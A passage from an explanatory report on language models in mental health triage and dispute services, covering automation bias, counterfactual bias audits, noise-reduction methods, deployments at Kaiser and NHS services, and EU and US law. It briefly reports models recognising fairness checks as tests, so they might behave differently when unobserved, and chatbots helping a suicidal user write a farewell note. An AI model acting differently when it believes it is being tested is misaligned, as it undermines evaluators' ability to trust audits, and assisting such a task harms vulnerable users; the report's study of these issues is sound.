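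change in accuracy ≈ (share where only the model is right × chance of accepting its answer) − (share where only the person is right × chance of giving up their own)

In this study, that comes to about 0.23 × 0.64 − 0.07 × 0.35, a gain of 12 percentage points. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of tumour samples, the advice caused a net loss of accuracy. It led medical experts to correct 29 wrong assessments but abandon 38 right ones, out of 560. Time pressure made the errors caused by the advice larger but not more frequent.

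Nurses may be no better at rejecting bad advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 cases each, 11 of them with deliberately wrong recommendations. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they lost points for doing so and reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The exact figure may not apply to real work, because the researchers could not check the qualifications of the participants, who came from an online panel, and a hospital would not knowingly buy a tool that was wrong about half the time.

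Clinicians also ignore good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases. A service that only warned its staff against trusting AI could lead them to ignore more good advice.

### Explanations and citations

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should help people spot errors by letting them check the reasoning. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles with the help of an AI system. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, and others also saw a language model's explanation. Correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points without the explanation and 13.4 with it, while wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points without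 it and 21.1 with it.

By these figures, the explanations help on balance only if the system is right more than about 58% of the time. In the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots got only 20% of intermediate cases right. The tasks are very different, but a persuasive explanation would probably do harm in those intermediate cases.

The same researchers found that 153 primary care physicians resisted the wrong explanations and benefited from AI help even when it was wrong. Expertise may well protect people, but the physicians' task was also much harder. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses that bad advice could change.

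In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answers. However, the step-by-step answers were right more often (80% compared with 75%), which could account for much of the second difference. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a model's analysis to predictions of income and reoffending did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the predictions.

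Citations have the same double effect as explanations. Chanda and colleagues' study included cases where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the support themselves, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. Either way, checking the sources did not stop physicians from giving up correct answers in most of the cases where they thought a source supported the model.

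### Counsellors and mediators at work

The best record of crisis workers using such advice comes from a WhatsApp helpline in India. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied an assistant that drafts replies on request, which counsellors can then send, edit or discard. Of 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using the assistant, 27,778 contained substantial edits to a draft. The rest seem to be a mix of drafts that counsellors sent almost unchanged and some they rejected, so the study doesn't give a clear acceptance rate.

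Most of the edits changed the flow of the conversation. Counsellors removed a question in 55% of the edited messages and an expression of empathy in 33%. Some complained that the assistant moved on to coping techniques before the client had opened up, and removing its early questions may partly correct for this. But a counsellor with three chats open might send the next draft unedited, and because the whole helpline uses the same assistant, any bias that counsellors miss is repeated across its chats.

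Nearly all of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey found the assistant helpful. Some said it had pointed out things they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband. More than half of the 20 interviewed worried about losing skills, and one feared being unprepared for telephone calls, where it would not be available. These are the counsellors' impressions. The researchers did not measure how clients fared or whether counsellors caught dangerous drafts.

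There is less evidence about mediators. Bergen and Kraus did not test how mediators would use their system's report. A report that describes the dispute without recommending terms resembles Adam and colleagues' flag, and might leave the mediator more freedom. It could still mislead by omission. For example, it might describe the separated parents' disagreement over the flat in detail but leave out the mother's remark that she just wants it over with. The mediator would then have an incomplete 

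account, but no wrong recommendation to reject.

### When a reviewer removes a bias

Reviewers are most likely to correct a model if they form their own opinion first. Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision. Having information that the model lacks should also help reviewers. A counsellor who hears someone shouting in the background has a reason to overrule a low triage code, but one who reads only the model's summary has little basis for doing so.

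The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Triage staff would probably agree with a model more often if they could accept its code with one click but had to write a reason for changing it.

Even a careful reviewer may miss a bias against a group, because it shows up only when someone compares many cases. In Adam and colleagues' experiment, a clinician who read about a distressed Black man could not know that the model would have suggested medical help for a white man in the same state.

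Suppose a model wrongly recommends sending the police to 20 of every 100 Black callers and 10 of every 100 white callers. If reviewers accept half of these recommendations in each group, the police wrongly go to 10 Black callers and 5 white callers. Review halves the errors, but Black callers are still twice as likely to suffer one. If the reviewers share some of the model's bias, and accept 60% of the wrong recommendations about Black callers but 40% of those about white callers, the police wrongly go to 12 Black callers and 4 white callers. Errors are still far fewer than without review, but Black callers are now three times as likely to suffer one.

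## Methods for reducing variation and bias

Running a model several times and taking the majority answer makes its judgements more consistent but doesn't remove bias. Adjusting its answers to fit local cases reduces bias but leaves most of the variation. Combining independent judgements from a person and a model can reduce both to some extent, although the main tests of this did not involve mental health.

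A service first needs to know whether its model's judgements are inconsistent or biased, because inconsistency can easily look like bias in a test.

### A counterfactual audit from start to finish

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten openly available models on 352 well-documented records from a children's emergency department. Each model assigned every record a level on the Emergency Severity Index, then rated the same record again with one line of context added. The added lines covered 18 kinds of detail, including race, language, insurance, housing and psychiatric history. The prompt defined all five levels and told the models to ignore such details.

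The researchers also ran the unchanged records five times. Seven models gave the same answer every time. Another did so for only 4% of the records, so they dropped it from the rest of the audit.

Overall, an added line changed the level in 16.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 5.3% for a version the researchers had trained further on triage cases. Larger models and medical models were not reliably better. GPT-OSS-120B and MedGemma-27B-IT each changed about 41% of their answers. The table shows the results for psychiatric history.

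| Added line | Model | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| No psychiatric history | Further-trained version | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and earlier psychiatric hospital stay | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and earlier psychiatric hospital stay | Further-trained version | 3.4% | 4.8% |

A psychiatric history mostly made Qwen2.5-7B treat a child as more urgent, whereas in Jarrett's study of emergency records, sicker patients with such a history could lose priority. Subtracting the "less urgent" column from the "more urgent" column gives a net shift of +12.5 points with a history and −7.7 points without one, a gap of about 20 points. Further training reduced the gap to about 7 points.

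Some of these changes may be clinically justified. If a teenager arrives drowsy, an earlier psychiatric hospital stay makes an overdose more likely, so a nurse might reasonably see her sooner. The prompt told the models to ignore psychiatric history, which may have been a bad instruction for a case like hers. Aljohani and colleagues therefore call every change "counterfactual sensitivity" and use "potential bias" only for changes with no clinical justification.

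Telling the two apart requires clinical review. Clinicians could read the records for which the model's answer changed, without seeing its answers, and decide how urgent each child's case was. Ideally, different clinicians would read the versions with and without the added line. For Qwen2.5-7B and the line about a psychiatric diagnosis, that would mean reviewing 56 records.

A model could also pass this kind of audit by ignoring everything added to a record. To rule that out, the researchers added signs of real danger. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the further-trained model chose a more urgent level for every record, and the original model did so for 86% of them.

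The audit excluded cases that were mainly about behavioural health, so it shows how psychiatric history affects the models' handling of other complaints but not how they would handle a call like Jane's. The further-trained model did well on a second set of 245 handbook-style cases, but its training had also included 245 handbook-style cases. If the two sets overlap, the second test is much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

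Stating that a child was white changed 15.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and stating that a child was Black changed 19.0%. Most of this apparent sensitivity to race could be sensitivity to any extra line of text, because nobody added a neutral line for comparison.

### Telling instability from bias

Changing a detail about a patient also changes the text, and models react to changes in text even when the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. Because the two rates are similar, the first is not strong evidence of gender bias.

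An audit can use two baselines. The first repeats the identical case to measure random variation. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each on a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The second baseline, usually the stricter one, rewords the case without changing its meaning, altering about as many words as the real test does. When Yang and colleagues retested two Llama models on medical cases with altered gender or tone, 14 of 24 effects were larger than random variation, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of rewording.

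In an invented example, researchers audit two models on 1,000 calls each and count how many triage codes change.

| Change to the call | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical repeat) | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless rewording | 140 | 140 |
| Patient's gender | 150 | 150 |
| Gender changes in which the woman got the less urgent code | 76 | 120 |
| Gender changes in which the man got the less urgent code | 74 | 30 |

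Both models changed 150 codes when the gender changed, but they would have changed about 140 after any small edit. The totals are the same, so the models differ only in the direction of their changes. Model X's changes went against women and men almost equally, so it is unstable rather than biased. Model Y's changes went against women four times as often as against men.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show mathematically why totals are such a weak test. For a yes-or-no decision,

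expected share of changed decisions = average share that change on repeats + δ²

where δ is how much the detail changes the probability of a yes. Suppose a model would send a crisis team to a woman 50% of the time and to a man in the same state 60% of the time. Two runs disagree 50% of the time for the woman and 48% for the man, an average of 49%. One run for each disagrees 50% of the time. A difference of ten percentage points in care has added only one point to the share of changed decisions, so an audit that finds no more changes than its baseline has not shown that a model is fair.

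Small disturbances in a text can also create the appearance of bias. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested four models on 3,822 short answers to stereotyped questions, such as which of two employees lacked stamina. The models decided whether each answer favoured one person, the other or neither, first without added typos and then with typos in about three words in ten. With the typos, Llama-3.1-8B switched from "neither" to one of the people 240 times and the other way twice. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, with 30 switches in one direction and 24 in the other.

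These models judged text, not patients, so the result applies to triage only indirectly. But researchers who use a weak model to grade replies for bias may overestimate the bias. And if an audit imitates callers with limited English by adding spelling mistakes, the model's reaction to the spelling can be mistaken for a reaction to the group. The distinction may not matter to those callers, because if they do make more mistakes, a model that handles mistakes badly will serve them worse.

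Some biases remain when researchers compare a model's results with a baseline. Yang and colleagues found that changing the subject of a biography from male to female shifted two models away from "professor" and towards "nurse". In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), adding the word "Black" changed five models' scores on a selection task by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for "White" and less than 0.01 for the neutral word "standing".

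Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models under 24 combinations of model and settings. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and changing a patient's identity altered answers about as often as repeating the question did. The choice of model mattered far more. The same white male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings. The results don't rule out modest differences between groups in opioid decisions, so they don't prove the models are fair.

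### What each method can fix

| Method | Effect on noise | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale or stepwise prompt | Usually reduces it | Uncertain |
| Majority of repeated runs | Reduces it | None, and can make a common error more common |
| Thresholds fitted to local cases | None | Reduces an overall lean |
| Removing identity details | None | Reduces direct reactions to those details |
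| Swapping order and names | Reduces it slightly | Cancels a lean towards one position or name |
| Further training | Can reduce it | Reduces some biases but may add others |
| Independent human and model judgements | Reduces it | Reduces biases that the person and model don't share |

Some methods can reduce variation but increase bias. For example, training a model on one hospital's past decisions may make its judgements vary less, but it will then repeat that hospital's mistakes more consistently than the staff did.

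### Scales, prompts and repeated runs

A fixed scale that defines each level of urgency and a prompt that takes the model through the decision step by step both leave less room for different readings of the question. In the German emergency study, the stepwise prompt brought models closer to the nurses' codes. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, the least repeatable decision was whether to advise caution with a controlled drug, for which the prompt gave no criteria. The answer differed in 17.9% of pairs of runs, compared with 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care. The missing criteria may explain this, or the question may have been harder.

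Instructions often fail to remove a bias. The models in the triage audit were given clear definitions and explicitly told to ignore psychiatric history, but it still affected their responses. The audit did not test the models without this instruction, so whether it helped is unknown.

Majority voting means running the case an odd number of times and keeping the most common answer. Voting over five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in Bellibatlu and colleagues' main test. It works best when one answer is clearly ahead. If a model codes Alex as B 80% of the time and C otherwise, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, but two majority votes of five disagree only 11% of the time. If B and C are equally likely, voting does not reduce disagreement.

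Voting can also make a model worse. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that voting increases confidence in an error when the wrong answer is the most common one. A model that gives the wrong code 60% of the time will give it about 68% of the time when the code is chosen by majority vote over five runs.

A panel of different models has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the models make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the best panels mixed leading models with openly available ones.

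### Fitting thresholds to local cases

To adjust a model's thresholds, a service runs the model on past calls with trusted codes, then changes how it interprets the answers. This kind of relabelling made chatbots more accurate in the psychiatric triage study. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a similar approach for models that approve other models' answers too readily. Voting could not fix this leniency, so the researchers fitted a correction using examples with known answers.

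The service must still decide how many needless visits it would accept to avoid one missed emergency. Emergencies are also rare, so the service may learn little from local data about the most dangerous errors. If its 400 trusted calls include 20 emergencies, a model that misses 14% of emergencies would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 and looking safe. The service would also have to repeat the work whenever the model changed. A single threshold for everybody also doesn't remove a bias against one group.

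### Removing or swapping details

Removing names, pronouns and race from a record stops the model from reacting to them directly, but this may solve a fairly small problem. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which covered 11 models, demographic changes altered 2.2% of decisions on average, within the study's 5% allowance for noise, while signs of authority altered 5.8%.

Removing demographic details also rarely removes every clue to a patient's group. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that a simple program could infer patients' demographic group better than chance from clinical summaries that seldom stated it. Phrases in the notes that express doubt about the patient would remain too. Removing more text would eventually take out information a clinician needs. For example, Riley's account of hearing his grandmother would be harder to interpret without knowing his background.

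Swapping keeps the details of a case but changes their positions. For the separated parents, a service could have the model propose a division of the flat's value twice, once with the mother's account first and once with the father's, then average the two proposals. If the model gives an extra 5% to whoever comes first, the average cancels it. Swapping the parents' names cancels a lean towards one gender in the same way. Some proposals, such as where the daughter should live, can't be sensibly averaged, so if the two runs disagree, the mediator should decide what to do.

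Checking whether the order of options affects verdicts is worthwhile even with strong models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing two options changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 14.7% of a much stronger model's. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested how five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judged applicants and patients who differed only in name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference between groups. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference.

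But when asked what the most obvious comparisons were for, the models described them as checks for fairness or bias 89% of the time, so their judgements might differ in cases that don't look like tests. Swapping also can't correct a preference for the parent who writes longer messages or has better figures, because that parent benefits in both runs.

### Further training

Further training adjusts the model itself, using cases paired with the desired answers. Aljohani and colleagues trained the version of Qwen2.5-7B in the triage audit on about 117,000 case descriptions and the triage levels that nurses had assigned to them. The resulting model was small enough that a hospital could run it on its own computers, and irrelevant details affected it much less than they affected far larger models.

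Training on the nurses' levels is also the main risk, because a counterfactual test might not reveal mistakes that the model learned from them. Few crisis services have 100,000 trusted cases to train on, and the cases they do have probably contain many of the disagreements between clinicians described earlier.

### Independent judgements from people and models

People who see a model's answer before deciding tend to follow it too often or ignore it when it is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an alternative in which a person and a model judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

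The researchers reconstructed this procedure from more than 41,000 human judgements in ten existing data sets, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the model's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When the model was right and a person initially disagreed, that person switched to the model's answer 34% of the time after seeing its advice, while an independent second person chose that answer 71% of the time.

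Accuracy with the procedure was 10.4 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice when the model was right, but 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. By those figures, the procedure helps only if the model is right more than about 53% of the time. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric triage study were right in 53% of cases. The comparison is rough because those cases had four possible answers rather than two, but a service should probably correct the model's thresholds before using it in the procedure.

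Combining judgements works because people and models make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 cases with those of five models from around 2024. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time.

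A live trial gave a less clear result. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases either with ordinary resources or with an AI system that compared their assessment with its own and pointed out the differences. Accuracy was 75% with ordinary resources, 82% with the system when the clinician went first, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with the system. When a model is that accurate, the clinician may mainly help by catching rare errors that an average doesn't show.

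### Remedies without AI

A second clinician's independent opinion also reduces noise. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that the combined separate diagnoses of two physicians were more accurate than one physician's, and that accuracy kept rising in groups of up to nine. Groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Combining opinions does not remove biases that the clinicians share.

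The main drawback of having two clinicians rate every call is staff time. They would make 200 judgements for 100 calls, compared with about 133 under Berger and colleagues' procedure if the model and the first clinician disagreed on a third of the calls. A good model may also improve accuracy more than another clinician would, as Zöller and colleagues found when they added one of their two best models to a group of physicians.

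Structured interviews, in which every clinician asks the same questions in the same order, address variation in the information collected, as does the checklist used in Norway and Sweden. The model corrections described here (voting, relabelling and swapping) work only on what the caller happened to mention. A clinician with a fixed list would ask Jane whether Alex already has the tablets, and the answer might settle which code applies. There seems to be no direct comparison between structured interviews and these corrections.

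## Use in services and the rules that apply

Health services already use software to sort people who ask for mental health care, but the best-documented tools are fixed questionnaires and narrow prediction programs, not language models that judge urgency. The laws that apply mostly require a human to make the decision, and few require anyone to test whether the software is consistent or fair.

Journalists and companies tend to call all of this software AI, despite important differences. A fixed questionnaire adds up a person's answers and compares the total with set cutoffs, so the same answers always produce the same result. A prediction program uses patterns in past patients' records to estimate one thing, such as the most likely diagnosis. A language model can take a description in someone's own words, like Jane's, and write advice about it, but small changes in her wording can change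 the advice.

### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and care provider, changed how it sorts mental health patients in Northern California in late 2023 and early 2024. The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW, 2026) described the change in a complaint to state and federal regulators in July. Licensed therapists used to take the calls, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each to ask about the person's history, screen for self-harm and choose the next step. According to the union, patients now either fill in an online form called an e-visit or speak to clerical staff, who read out set questions in calls that typically last less than three minutes.

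The e-visit has 15 multiple-choice questions, eight from a standard depression questionnaire (the PHQ-9) and seven from a standard anxiety questionnaire (the GAD-7). The union reported what the form offered in four trials between April and June 2026.

| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What the e-visit offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps or health classes |
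| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with the same company |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with a different company, or therapy at Kaiser |

The last row shows the highest score the form allows, from a person who reported every symptom "nearly every day". Nothing on the form indicated how soon that person could expect an appointment.

The e-visit leaves out the ninth question of the full PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Its opening page tells people who have such thoughts to phone their local clinic, and people in an emergency to call 911. This relies on patients in crisis to triage themselves before they reach the questions. Alex could answer all 15 questions truthfully without the form recording that she intends to take an overdose.

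This system probably repeats its answers better than any language model or clinician. The union objects that the answers can be wrong and that a single point can move a patient across a cutoff. In its own trials, however, mild and moderate scores led to the same offer.

In *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026), a Kaiser triage clinician whose team had shrunk from nine people to three said she had seen delays of weeks, and cases in which the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. A psychologist said patients she referred for intensive care sometimes ended up in group classes. These accounts deserve investigation, but they don't show how common such errors are or whether they have increased. Clinicians who handle complaints see the patients the system failed and few of those it served well. The union is also in a contract dispute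 with Kaiser and helps fund the outlet that first published the article.

In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), a Kaiser spokesperson denies that the e-visit uses AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. The spokesperson says that licensed professionals make those decisions and that patients can phone a person instead. On the union's own evidence, the form does look more like a scored questionnaire than AI. But a clinician may still not see the answers in time. Kaiser has written that a health professional reviews e-visits and replies within four hours, while the union's screenshots show referrals appearing within seconds, so any review might happen after the patient already has a referral.

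Kaiser also points to its waiting times. It reports an average wait of six days for non-urgent appointments and says that patients get urgent ones within 48 hours, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*. Kaiser Permanente (2026) reported in March that it had 25% more licensed mental health clinicians in the region than five years earlier. These figures don't resolve the complaint about triage. If the form wrongly classed an urgent patient as routine and Kaiser saw them six days later, the waiting-time figures would count this as a success.

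California's Department of Managed Health Care is investigating. In the contract talks, the union wants a clause stating that AI is meant to assist employees, not replace them. Kaiser proposed a joint committee on AI instead, but the union rejected this outright, according to Sims and Smith's *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (2026). Kaiser had already reached a broader agreement with a different group of unions. MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls that agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major health employer to give workers a voice in all phases of AI use. Four days of mediation in August made no progress, according to NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026).

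### Self-referral in England

England's NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression, use software to gather information from people before a clinician assesses them. About 40% of the services use a chatbot called Limbic Access, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the health service on treatments and technology. The chatbot collects a person's details and symptoms, goes through standard questionnaires and writes a report for the clinician. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* explains that it also uses machine learning to infer likely diagnoses. If someone reports an acute risk such as suicidal intent, it directs them to emergency services and alerts the local service.

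*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared 21,568 patients who referred themselves through Limbic with 43,294 who came by other routes, such as a phone call or a family doctor. The Limbic patients had shorter assessments and shorter waits, dropped out less and recovered more often. They also changed treatment level less often, which is the closest the study comes to measuring the quality of triage, since a patient placed at the right level should not need to move.

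The results are encouraging, but patients were not assigned to a route at random. The researchers had no demographic information on the people who came by other routes. They adjusted for severity but measured it by the treatment level each patient was assigned, which the chatbot's report may have influenced. Some of the time saved may also come from scheduling, because the provider used the chatbot's scores to book shorter assessments for milder cases. And a patient who stays at the wrong level because nobody notices the mistake would count as correctly placed.

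Rollwage and colleagues think the early clinical information improved outcomes, because patients who gave it did better than Limbic users who gave only the minimum. But only 3% of users gave the minimum, and people who skip the questions may also be less committed to treatment. Limbic developed the product and employed several of the researchers, including the lead author.

The same company studied who uses the chatbot. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 services that adopted it with 14 similar ones that relied on web forms and other routes, over the three months before and after each launch. The comparison covered about 129,400 referred people. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, a later summary by the same researchers, gives the final figures. Referrals rose by 15% in services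 with the chatbot and by 6% in the others. Where the chatbot was used, they rose by 40% among Black patients, 39% among Asian patients and 179% among non-binary patients.

The last figure probably starts from a small number, which makes the increase sound larger than it is. A service with ten non-binary referrals in a quarter would go to about 28. The increase in referrals from ethnic minorities still counts in the chatbot's favour. Users' comments suggest it may have happened because some people found it easier to ask for help when they didn't have to face another person's judgement.

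These studies recorded who came and how they fared, but did not test whether the chatbot would describe the same symptoms differently if the patient's ethnicity changed. A service could attract more Black patients and still send its clinicians less accurate reports about them.

Self-referral can also put people off. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, a study of talking therapy services in South London, found that many ethnic minority groups were less likely than White British people to refer themselves. It cites interviews in which patients on low incomes felt dismissed when a doctor told them to refer themselves. A chatbot that makes self-referral easier might narrow that gap, but closing other referral routes might widen it.

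NICE approved Limbic and a similar product, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, for three years, on condition that the companies collect more evidence. It judged the risk low because a clinician still does the assessment and people can be referred in other ways. But its clinical and patient experts worried that the software might select which information a clinician sees and so lead to a wrong diagnosis. NICE also noted that chatbots may misunderstand people who speak English as an additional language, and that victims of domestic violence may avoid them because they fear who will read their answers.

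The guidance calls for evidence on the quality of the information, its effect on clinical decisions, the time saved, costs and users' opinions. It does not specifically call for evidence on whether the chatbot produces the same report twice, or whether its errors affect one group more than others. Both would be fairly cheap to test with invented patients.

Limbic's record in the United States is more disputed. Staff at Rogers Behavioral Health, a provider with facilities in ten states, told Romeo that more patients arrived at the wrong level of care after Rogers began using Limbic's products. One worker described a patient at severe risk of suicide who needed inpatient care but was admitted to the least intensive programme in the building. Rogers replied that only its licensed clinicians decide on admission and placement. Both accounts could be true. A clinician can make the final decision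 and still rely too much on the software's report, as people did in the experiments on AI advice described earlier. Without placement figures from before and after the change, nobody outside Rogers can tell whether the software caused any increase in wrong placements.

*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* describes a hospital clinic that introduced AI-assisted triage. Intake calls averaged about six minutes, compared with 45 minutes for a nurse in the old system, and the wait for the clinic's general programme fell from about seven months to two. But the clinic began offering online therapy at the same time, which could account for much of the shorter wait.

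### Chatbots that people use on their own

Many people in distress never reach a triage service and ask ChatGPT or Claude instead. Transluce designed its August 2026 evaluation with these people in mind, using 157 simulated users who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped to define the 14 behaviours that automated judges checked for. The models tested dated from May 2024 to July 2026.

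The newer models reinforced delusions and mania much less often, and they almost never endorsed or assisted suicide. Many of the remaining failures occur when a model treats the person's situation as a practical task. For example, a user who asks for help with a farewell note to their family may get help only with the writing.

Transluce also had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their public apps with the developer interfaces that researchers normally test. The apps displayed banners with crisis resources more often but were not generally safer otherwise. The earlier study found that chatbots answered the riskiest questions about suicide directly much less often in apps. The results may differ because that study tested different models and scored direct answers to single questions, while Transluce scored 14 behaviours over whole conversations. An app might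 well refuse to answer a blunt question about poisons and still go along with a delusion over 20 messages.

Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary users come to harm. It could test the oldest models only through developer interfaces, because the companies had removed them from their apps. It also depended on the companies for access, although it published the template of its agreements with them. None of the 14 behaviours amounts to choosing a triage code, so a model that did well might still send half of all routine cases for an urgent assessment.

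### Services for people in dispute

AI in dispute services mostly advises the parties, but in at least one arbitration service it drafts the decision. In arbitration, unlike in mediation, the parties agree to let a third person decide for them, and the decision is usually binding. A party who thinks a mediator's suggestion is biased can refuse it, but overturning a biased arbitration award usually requires persuading a court to set it aside, which is hard.

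Separated parents can already use several such tools. OurFamilyWizard, an app for parents who share custody, flags hostile wording before a message goes out, much like the software tested with couples. In Australia, the online service amica suggests how a separating couple might divide their property, based on what similar couples have agreed and how courts usually decide. It is meant for couples on reasonably good terms. The mother who just wants it over with might look like a suitable user because she isn't arguing, even though she is giving up.

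A suggestion based on what similar couples agreed can also repeat an old bias. If wives who knew little about the family's finances tended to accept too small a share, their settlements would become part of the norm shown to the next couple. The suggestion would be consistent, and neither party would have an obvious reason to question it.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, offers an online service that doesn't use a language model. People with a small claim or a dispute over a shared building first answer scripted questions, which lead them to legal information and template letters. If the parties can't settle, a human tribunal member makes a binding decision. Using a script avoids the risk of a model misreading an angry message, but a script also can't detect that someone sounds frightened.

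In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. Consistency is easier to test here than in mediation because researchers could run the same file many times, swap the parties' names and compare the awards. The human reviewer can catch obvious mistakes, but might not notice if the system slightly favoured contractors over owners across many cases.

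None of these services seems to have published a test of that kind.

### European law

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. These include triaging patients in emergency care, classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for sending help. The list also covers systems that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). The Act's introductory text limits the dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

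A model that coded calls like Jane's would probably be covered. A chatbot that books people with mild anxiety into therapy might not be on the list, although it could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. An AI arbitrator is much closer to the judicial use that the Act describes than an app that softens angry messages. An AI mediator is harder to classify because it doesn't decide anything, but a signed settlement can bind the parties, and a model that tells two parents what a court would probably award them is applying the law to their case.

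The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout their life. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee and override it, and stays aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention by name.

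The Act sets no limit on how often a triage model may assign a different triage code to the same case, and it doesn't require a counterfactual test. A developer could examine its training data carefully and still miss a bias that only such a test would reveal.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed here. They already apply unless that postponement has become law.

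### American law

California's rules on triage are stricter than its rules on AI, so it may not matter much whether Kaiser's form counts as AI. As NUHW quotes it, state law defines triage for health plans as an assessment through communication with a doctor, nurse or other qualified professional. Unlicensed staff may ask questions on a professional's behalf, but may not use the answers to assess anyone's condition or decide when a patient needs to be seen. If the regulator finds that the e-visit performs triage and that no professional is involved, the form could be unlawful even though it is only a scored questionnaire. A law professor Romeo consulted agreed that a licensed professional must decide the level of care.

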